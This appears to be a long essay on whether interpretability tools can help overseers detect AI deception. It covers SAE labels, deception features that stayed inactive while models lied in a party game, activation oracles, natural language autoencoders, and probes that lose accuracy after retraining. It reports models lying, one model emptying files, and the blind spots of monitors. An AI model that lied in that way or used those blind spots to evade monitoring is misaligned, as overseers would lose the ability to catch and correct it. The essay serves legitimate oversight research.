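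Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on summaries of bills in the US Congress and on short Wikipedia passages. Their method covered the main concepts 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as the trained tools did, and they found the SAE labels often generic. The comparison was not entirely even, because they had to add legal documents to the database before the method worked on the bills, but did not retrain the SAE on such documents. Still, the results suggest that people can learn a good deal about an activation from the passages that resemble it, without a label.

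### Deception features that stayed inactive

"Deception" is the label an overseer would most like to trust. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Secret Agenda* with an invented transcript of a party game. The model has secretly drawn the role of the villains' leader, and the other players demand to know which side it is on, but it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

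The researchers then looked at labelled features from a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least one concept.

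DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 games per model and call these results preliminary. The cause of the failure is also unclear. The labels may be inaccurate, or they may correctly describe features that respond to stories and news reports about deception, which are much more common in training text than a model's own lies. More specific features may have activated on the lies instead. Or the model may have treated the game as role-play, a difficulty that Smith and colleagues raised about deception tests in general. In any of these cases, a monitor using only these features would have missed most of the false statements.

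DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared the average activity of 65,000 features when it traded and when it refused. The two groups separated clearly, which the researchers took as a sign that unlabelled activity could help people assess risk. They repeated the analysis on a smaller model whose features did have labels. The features that differed most included "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". Any trade order, legal or not, would probably activate these, so the method may only have separated trades from refusals, a problem nobody could have spotted without the labels.

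### New words for the model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that better labelling would not be enough. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a machine concept that looks familiar will differ from ours in ways we have yet to discover. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". People tend to assume from that name that the neuron works like human sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind people that they still have to learn what it means.

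They add that successful words have a useful level of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" is too general. Similarly, a complete description of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a broad remark about its behaviour is too general. People can also combine new words with old ones, for example to ask for an answer that is short but good in the machine's sense.

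One objection is that ordinary language can already describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if we had to describe what a house is each time. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument needs, since they mainly show that we lack short expressions for machine concepts. Long descriptions could work in an occasional investigation, but not in a monitor that reports on thousands of transcripts.

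Hewitt and colleagues expect models that surpass people to share fewer of our concepts, because a system that can do what we cannot probably relies on distinctions we do not make. This responds to another objection, that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. Their example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and which no human concept yet explains. Their argument is plausible for Go, but it is less clear that it applies to deception, which models have mostly learned about from human writing.

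Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to teach a model a new word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the model. They then collect prompts x that contain the new word, each with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, and choose the embedding E that minimises

average of L(x, y₊, y₋)

where the loss L is low when the model favours the preferred response. Training changes only E, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

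In one experiment, researchers replaced the word "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on the test prompts with "ensure", but often did with the new word. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having found a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would have a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69 per cent, chance after ten guesses. A second new word, which stood for variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

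These two words convey human concepts to the model. To convey a concept from the model to people, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely good" in this new sense, but when asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused, saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. On average, Gemma scored such responses 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. People could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but the researchers had defined the concept themselves, as whatever Gemma scores highly. The experiment does not show that people can learn an unfamiliar category that an SAE has found.

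A model may be able to explain the new words to people. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a word trained to make a model give incorrect answers. The researchers asked the model open questions, such as what responses of this kind are like, and had Gemini summarise its replies. The summary correctly identified the behaviour, though not every question produced a useful answer for every word. These self-descriptions give people a first idea of what a new word means, but they are written in existing words, and people would need to check them against what the model does. The same paper found that new words worked better than examples in the prompt when the model had to combine several concepts, such as a short answer that also contained numbers.

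### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's own concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any human. Earlier researchers had found traces of concepts that people already had, such as king safety, in chess programs. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not have. Hewitt and colleagues cite Schut's study as evidence that people can learn alien concepts.

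Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished its choices of move. They kept concepts that another program could learn from examples and that did not seem to appear in human games. Four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

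The grandmasters learned from examples rather than from labels, so people can sometimes use a category before they have a word for it. But Schut and colleagues had already removed the concepts that the other program could not learn, and the study does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people cannot learn. It also had only four players and no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. The players also had years of training in chess, which Hewitt and colleagues consider important because people learn most easily what lies just beyond what they already know.

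Overseers lack some of these advantages. A chess player can check at once whether a move matches AlphaZero's. An overseer who has studied 50 examples of an unnamed feature can practise predicting when it will be active, but that practice does not show whether the feature is a sign of danger.

### Decoders that answer in ordinary language

Other researchers have tried to do without a list of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholders, and at each one a program adds an activation v from the monitored model to the oracle's own activation h:

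new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added arrow as long as h. The oracle then answers as if the activation were part of the question. Its training set of about a million examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after an activation.

An overseer can ask an oracle any question, including ones nobody planned for when training it. But the oracle learned its words from human text. If the monitored model has a concept that people lack, the oracle can only give the closest human description, and its answer doesn't show how close that description is.

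Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a question either. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the verbalizer when the result is close. Researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

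with both errors squared and averaged over many activations. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a residual of 20 to 40 per cent of the variance was missing from what the reconstructor could rebuild.

This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a text. They later penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. In early experiments without the summaries, some NLAs began to write garbled text even as the variance explained increased. The two copies could evidently pass information about activations in a code that people cannot read. The summaries keep the descriptions in human language, but they also introduce unknown biases, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

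### Is the decoder reading the model or the text?

A decoder might answer questions by recovering the original text from the activation, much as a person would by reading the transcript. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared a decoder that read activations with an ordinary copy of the same model that read the text. Both answered 64 per cent of questions correctly on average with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Ministral 8B the copy that read the text scored 68 per cent and the decoder 61.

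Li and colleagues also tested a decoder that had factual information the monitored model lacked. The decoder often used its own information to answer, so a correct answer did not show that the monitored model had that information. In oversight, a decoder might therefore identify a safety test from its description and report a suspicion that was never in the monitored model.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says text recovery is one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text written by the monitored model itself, but says they will probably solve only part of the problem.

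A fairer test is whether the oracle can report information that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, so it had learned something general about reading activations. But its answers about the secret word were mostly wrong, and it usually gave an answer even when it had little evidence.

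They also taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly named attributes such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. When asked directly, the models answered more than 80 per cent of these questions correctly, but they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Some of the knowledge may therefore be hard to find in the activations.

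Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself. Its activations apparently held information that it could not use when asked. The advantage may disappear with a better reader, however, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text.

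### Does a successful description have to be true?

A description can identify something without being accurate. If someone points out "the woman with the red umbrella", we can find the right woman even if her umbrella is orange. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLA training has this weakness, because it rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor identify the activation, whether or not they explain what the activation does.

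Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions from one public NLA by using its own reconstructor to turn each description into an activation, then measuring how close that came to the real one. The right description scored better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in each description to something absent from the conversation. The original scored better than the false version in only 60.2 per cent of 35 comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

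The sample is small, and a person could catch these errors by reading the transcript. But overseers mainly want to know about the model's plans and beliefs, which they cannot look up there.

The weakness does not seem to come from a secret code. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, and the reconstructions hardly changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could also shuffle descriptions, paraphrase them or translate them into French with little loss. When they checked individual claims, broad themes were true more often than details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring words. They therefore advise reading NLAs for repeated themes.

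Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in the last 50 steps of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, as might be expected when a claim like "the model is processing text" is always true. They also found that longer training made NLAs worse at identifying a book's period or a mathematical technique even as reconstruction improved, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description.

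Researchers can test a description more directly by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, edited related words to match, and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model wrote a line with the new rhyme in about half the attempts. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used.

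Descriptions of beliefs are harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and pushed the activations toward or away from a direction for evaluation awareness. NLA reports of such awareness generally rose and fell as expected, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The experiments are evidence that the model distinguishes tests from normal use, but not necessarily that it believes "this is a test".

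An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a test from thousands of unexpected behaviours. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

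Researchers gave another model the transcript and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the monitored model's behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two monitored models, and the result held for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but not how they were connected. Among edits that did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A readable vocabulary of this kind can suggest what the model is representing without showing why it acts as it does.

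### What an overseer can do with an unnamed category

An unnamed feature can still help an overseer detect sabotage. If the feature was active in 40 past cases of sabotage and hardly ever otherwise, the overseer has good reason to read the next transcript in which it is active. That transcript may show plainly what the model did. Names matter less for this kind of detection than for anything else an overseer does, but the overseer needs past cases that people have already recognised as sabotage.

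Without such cases, it is hard to know which features to watch. Suppose an overseer has a dictionary of 65,000 features and sets an alarm for each one to go off on the one per cent of ordinary transcripts where that feature is most active. An ordinary transcript would set off 650 alarms on average. Labels let people ignore the alarms for Korean text or punctuation. An unnamed feature could represent a danger that nobody thought to list, but people would miss its alarm among hundreds of harmless ones.

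Comparing models depends less on names, because researchers can track how often an unnamed feature is active as long as the same dictionary still works. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on and explains almost as much of the variance. A shared label would make comparison with a new model easier but could hide a change in the label's meaning.

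People also need to know what a feature means to choose a sensible response. If the "guilt and shame" feature had been unnamed when Mythos Preview emptied the files, Anthropic would have known that something unusual was active, but not whether training on the episode might teach the model to ignore its scruples. A developer could still train the model to keep the feature's activation low, but the feature might be part of how the model recognises wrongdoing.

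The main harm of leaving a feature unnamed is to accountability. If the feature raises an alarm, a developer who delays the release cannot tell a regulator what the model was doing wrong, and one who releases the model anyway cannot explain why the alarm was unimportant. Outsiders could check how the feature's value was calculated but not whether the developer's decision was sound. They would be better off with passages on which the feature's value was high, middling and low, together with its past false alarms, because they could then argue about what the passages have in common. A name such as "manipulation", written in lower case to show that it is provisional, would make that discussion easier without encouraging them to take the word at face value.

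## When are two internal features the same feature? What homology teaches

A feature's record of past alarms helps an overseer only while the monitor still uses the same feature. If Anthropic wants to keep monitoring for whatever activated the "strategic manipulation" feature in Mythos Preview, it may later move the monitor to another layer, retrain the SAE with a new seed, fine-tune the model or replace it with a successor. Each change produces new directions, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, is the old feature. A shared label isn't enough to identify it, because two features labelled "manipulation" can respond to different things.

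Anatomists face a similar problem when they compare animals. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper look different and do different jobs, yet anatomists treat them as the same part. They call this sameness homology, and they have argued for nearly two centuries about how to define and test for it.

### The same organ in different animals

In 1843 the British anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He contrasted it with an analogue, a part that does the same job as a part of another animal. An insect's air tubes and a human windpipe both carry air, but the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had already argued that they were not the same organ, because they develop differently.

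Brigandt's *Homology* describes two criteria that anatomists used, before they accepted evolution, to match parts across species. Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire relied on position, because a bone usually stays next to the same bones even though its shape and function may change from species to species. Von Baer checked whether adult parts grew from the same beginnings in the embryo. The two criteria sometimes gave different answers, and anatomists in the late nineteenth century disagreed about which to trust.

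Darwin explained homology by descent. An arm and a flipper are the same part because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Suzuki and Saigo write in *A Category-theoretic Interpretation of the Homology Concept in Biology* that the zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester turned this explanation into a definition in 1870. Brigandt points out that anatomists' practice changed much less than the definition. They could not observe the ancestor, so they kept identifying homologues by position and development, and drew family trees afterwards.

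The German zoologist Adolf Remane later set out three criteria for homology: position, "special quality" (a likeness too detailed to be a coincidence) and intermediate forms. Intermediate forms can connect parts that no longer look alike. For example, a series of fossils connects two small bones in the human middle ear to the bones of a reptile's jaw joint.

Biologists also have names for likenesses that are easy to confuse with ordinary homology. Homoplasy is likeness that arose independently. An octopus and a human both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their last common ancestor had no such eye. Serial homology is the repetition of a part within one body, as with a crayfish's antennae and walking legs. In deep homology, parts that are not themselves homologous share old genetic machinery. A fly's compound eye and a mouse's eye have very different structures, but closely related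 genes help start the growth of both, and the mouse gene can make a fly grow extra fly eyes.

Biologists therefore have to say at which level two parts are the same. Brigandt notes that homologous structures can develop through different processes, and that the same gene can help build structures that are not homologous. Whether two parts are homologous also depends on how they are described. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings, because their common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly.

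### Patterson's tests

In 1982 the British palaeontologist Colin Patterson proposed three tests for a claim of homology. To pass the similarity test, two parts must resemble each other in position, structure or development.

Two parts fail the conjunction test if both occur in one organism. If angels existed, with both arms and feathered wings, a bird's wing could not be the same part as a human arm. Serial homologues, such as a crayfish's antennae and legs, fail this test because one animal has both.

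In the congruence test, biologists check whether a claimed homology agrees with other homologies. If the wings of bats and birds were homologous as wings, they would be evidence for a group containing just bats and birds. But bats share hair, milk and the bones of the middle ear with the other mammals, so biologists conclude that wings evolved separately in the two groups. The congruence test can reveal a homoplasy even when it passes both of the other tests.

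Mário de Pinna divided the work of judging homology into two stages in 1991. A "primary homology" is a proposal based on similarity, and it becomes a "secondary homology" if it proves congruent with the other characters on a tree. This partly answers Hull's objection that taxonomists must judge homology before they can fill in a matrix, because the entries are only proposals and the finished tree can overturn them. Ward Wheeler and colleagues rejected the division. Their software aligns DNA sequences and searches for the best tree at the same time, so it has no separate stage of proposals. In reply, de Pinna and Brower (2012) defended the two stages as a realistic account of how biologists make discoveries, and argued that both stages are recognisable even in Wheeler's approach.

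Patterson also belonged to the pattern cladists, who did not deny evolution but wanted to apply the tests without assuming an evolutionary explanation. They argued that biologists infer descent from an observed pattern of shared characters, so a definition of homology that already includes descent cannot provide independent evidence for it. Brady, in *Explanation, Description, and the Meaning of ‛Transformation’ in Taxonomic Evidence*, accepts that theory influences every observation, but argues that this theory need not be the one that later explains the observation.

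Pattern cladism has few supporters today, since most systematists want a classification to record ancestry, but its order of work is more widely shared. Assis and Brigandt, in *Homology*, regard common descent as a real cause of shared characters, yet they also have researchers delimit characters by similarity first, then build the hierarchy, and explain it by evolution last. Biologists still disagree about how to define homology. Göpel (2024), in *Synthesizing foundations in evolutionary morphology and a plea for conceptual explicitness*, sees no unified concept in sight and asks researchers to state which concept they are using.

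Pattern cladism is useful for interpretability because it separates the tests for homology from the explanation, common ancestry. Researchers can therefore apply the tests to two features even if their models have no common ancestor.

### The tests applied to features

Patterson's tests were for organisms, and extending them to features goes beyond his work. Interpretability researchers already use versions of them under other names.

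Researchers can test for similarity by running two models on the same texts and checking whether the two features are active on the same ones. If both features come from the same activation space, they can also compare the features' directions. The counterparts of Remane's intermediate forms are checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A feature that has changed a lot by the end of fine-tuning may have changed only slightly from each checkpoint to the next.

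One-to-one matching partly enforces the conjunction test. Suppose one SAE has a feature for punctuation, and another has separate features for commas and full stops. If the comma and full-stop directions are at right angles and the punctuation direction lies halfway between them, both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, so both would count as matches at a threshold of 0.7. But the comma and full-stop features are in the same dictionary, so they cannot both be the same feature as "punctuation". Paulo and Belrose avoided this double counting by allowing each feature only one match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count, in which several features can share a counterpart, and a strict one-to-one count.

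Leask and colleagues came closer to a direct conjunction test by inserting features from one SAE into another. Inserting a feature that the second SAE already had increased the reconstruction error because the feature was then counted twice. If each copy adds 3 units along the feature's direction, the rebuilt activation has 6 units where the original had 3.

To test for congruence, researchers can check whether a match agrees with other matches. Suppose a feature labelled "guilt" is usually active alongside features for apology and regret. If its proposed counterpart in another model is active alongside the counterparts of those features, the match becomes more credible. If it is active alongside the counterparts of cooking and sport instead, the resemblance is probably superficial.

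Researchers can also delete each of two matched features and compare the effects on the model's output, an experiment that has no counterpart in Patterson's tests. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test as well as how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper leaves open whether two features that pass would also get the same name in their respective dictionaries.

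| Test | In organisms | In features | Methods already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The parts agree in position, structure or development | The features are active on the same texts or have similar directions | Cosine matching, correlation of activity |
| Conjunction | The parts never occur together in one organism | The features are not separate entries in one dictionary | One-to-one matching, inserting features into another SAE |
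| Congruence | The claim fits the tree that other characters support | The features' neighbours also match | Comparison of nearest neighbours or distances |
| Causal effect | None of Patterson's tests | Deleting either feature changes the output in the same way | Ablation |

Owen would have objected to the causal test, because he called parts that share only a function analogues, not homologues. But an overseer has more reason than Owen did to care about function. If two features both make a model hide its mistakes, both are worth watching, whether or not they are homologous.

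### Two descriptions of one model

Two SAEs trained on one model with different seeds are like Sokal and Rohlf's two technicians, who described the same bees and recorded different characters. The model is the same, so any disagreement comes from the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities between matched features formed two distinct clusters, one of close counterparts and one of "orphans" paired with largely unrelated features. Most pairs are therefore clearly alike or clearly different, so the exact threshold matters less than it would if the similarities were spread evenly. Not every orphan is a different finding, because Gerasimov and colleagues showed that groups of unstable features can cover the same region in every run. Two anatomists might similarly agree on where a group of muscles lies but disagree about where one muscle ends and the next begins.

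Features in different layers of one model are more like serial homologues. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a model can carry the same information through many layers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) repeatedly selected the best layer for detecting harmful requests, each time using a different part of the data. In Llama 3.1 8B the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23, so information about harmfulness was available over a large part of the network. An overseer who treated alarms from all these layers as separate evidence would count the same information many times, like a taxonomist who describes one organ in several columns.

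### Do probes still work after retraining?

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a fine-tuned model descends from its base model in a fairly literal sense. It should therefore have inherited many of its internal directions, though possibly in altered form.

Tsatsos tested this with probes for harmful requests in four base models. Each had two successors, its developer's chat model and a reasoning model DeepSeek had trained on text written by its larger model R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the unchanged probes still did about as well as before. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words, their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

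Simple geometry suggests a larger loss. If a direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, an old probe should keep cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees. For the four reasoning models, the measured angles implied 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Part of the rotation was probably into directions at right angles to the probe's direction, which do not affect its score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, turned by similar amounts. The angle between an old direction and a new one is therefore poor evidence about whether they still do the same job.

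Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. Duan trained probes for four concepts on two models, applied twelve kinds of update to the models, and defined a large drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in a probe's AUC. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, caused large drops in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Forms of fine-tuning that need less compute caused large drops in 43 to 54 per cent of cases.

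Results varied greatly by concept. Across all updates, the probes for private information showed a large drop in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for the probes that Duan called "refusal-compliance". Duan trained the latter on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used for training, so Tsatsos may have chosen a concept that survives retraining unusually well.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The models still represented the concepts, but the old probes no longer pointed in the right direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

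### When the ranking holds but the alarm fails

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while an alarm also needs a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with updated versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so it gave almost no warning.

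A small calculation shows how this can happen. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where T is the threshold and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15 per cent. Harmful prompts also gain 1.3, so the ranking and the AUC stay exactly the same. Real updates can change the spread of the scores too, and Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread to account for most of the changes they measured.

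Shire and Kim also tested repairs of the kind that Duan recommends. One way of fitting the map left the false-alarm rate outside the acceptable range in all 27 cases, and a stricter version, limited roughly to rotations, left it outside in 13. A repair can therefore restore a probe's ranking but not its false-alarm rate. Choosing a new threshold from the probe's scores on stored harmless prompts was simpler and returned the rate to its target in all nine cases in the first phase of the study.

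In anatomy, a part can keep its identity while its size changes. Such a change matters more in monitoring, because a "deception" probe can track the right concept and still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

### Do dictionaries age in the same way?

An SAE trained on a base model sometimes works almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced the activations of a Mistral 7B chat model with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The base model's SAE preserved 98.85 per cent, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model. But for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

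Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the same features are active. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied the same SAE to one model throughout reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. The Jaccard overlap between the active features and those in the base model fell from 1 to 0.716, but the share of variance that the SAE left unexplained rose only from 52 to 54 per cent. Checking only reconstruction would have missed most of the change. This SAE already missed about half of the variance at the start, so a better one might have behaved differently.

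*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found a similar contrast in four versions of Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on a single task. Raw activations remained fairly stable, while the pattern of SAE features changed sharply, including some features unrelated to the task. Thresholds may explain part of this difference. If a feature becomes active at 1, a change in its input from 1.05 to 0.95 switches it off, even though the raw activations have hardly changed.

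Reinforcement learning can also make a probe less reliable. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), rewards for writing code lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting prevented about half the loss. Tsatsos, by contrast, found that some models barely changed during reinforcement learning, so knowing the training method is not enough to tell how much checking a monitor needs.

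The stage and position at which researchers read the activations also matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, across successive versions of OLMo, an openly documented model family. The probe directions were almost identical in the three versions after the base model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. An overseer would do better to start the comparison with the first post-trained version than with the base model.

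*Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well probes for authorship transfer between base and final models. The probes transferred with little loss when they read activations from within the text, but less well when they read them at the position where the model forms its answer. This is a problem for deception monitors, because an overseer often wants to know what a model is representing at that point.

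### Do separately trained models share features?

Separately trained models have no common ancestor, so they may represent the same distinctions along different directions. One model might represent harmful text along its first axis and medical text along its second, while another does the reverse. A probe that detects harmful text in the first model by reading the first axis would then flag medical text in the other model.

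Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided this problem by describing each activation through its relations to a shared set of examples. They ran several hundred "anchor" texts through each model and measured the angle between a new activation h and each anchor's activation a:

angle = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖))

If all of a model's activations rotate together, every coordinate can change, but the angles between activations stay the same. Bakker and Louizos train a probe on these angles, so it can work on a model with different axes, or even a different number of them. Their method resembles Geoffroy's way of identifying a bone by its neighbours when its shape was no help, though they do not present it as anatomy.

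Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than guessing, although the two models have the same width and number of layers. Probes based on anchors did much better. When moved to another model, they kept about 91 per cent of their AUC above chance for identifying correct answers to trivia questions, 88 per cent for predicting whether a mathematical solution would succeed and 85 per cent for detecting unsafe responses.

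Some transfers failed completely. Probes for mathematical success trained on other models had an AUC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.785. GPT-OSS represented the distinction but organised it differently from the other models. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model, so a successful match for one concept is weak evidence that another will match.

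Bakker and Louizos also hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which anchor in the other. Using only the distances among the anchors, they recovered 20.7 per cent of the correct pairs, compared with 0.16 per cent by chance. This is a form of congruence, since each proposed pair has to fit with the rest. Most of the pairs were wrong, yet probes that used them kept more than 90 per cent of their original AUC.

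### Are models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general reason for such agreement. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If so, an overseer could expect important categories to recur in future models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Several measures of overall similarity give higher scores to wider models even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. For two 32-layer models, that means 1,024 comparisons, and the highest score is likely to overstate the similarity.

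Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairing between the two models' activations, so that one model's activation for a text was paired with the other model's activation for a different text. They did this many times and counted a real similarity score as evidence only if it exceeded the scores that shuffling normally produced. After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared.

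Agreement about close neighbours survived. To measure it, Gröger and colleagues found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. For unrelated models comparing n items, the expected share of neighbours in common is k/(n − 1), or 1 per cent for k = 10 and n = 1,001. Real models shared more neighbours than chance predicts, even when one processed images and the other text, but they did not agree on the distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near which others.

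*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also concludes that models agree more on relations than on distances, and it looks for shared relations across the whole set of items as well as among close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains why this matters for the original hypothesis, which in its idealised form implies that models will agree on distances, although its main measure checks only which items are neighbours. For oversight, shared neighbours could help find a counterpart for an old category, but they give little reason to reuse that category's threshold, which depends on how far apart the scores are.

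If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, we should also expect models to share concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one possible reason for universality, the recurrence of features and circuits across models. The paper also describes a weaker version of universality, in which models share general principles but implement them with different features and circuits. An overseer would then have much less to match across models.

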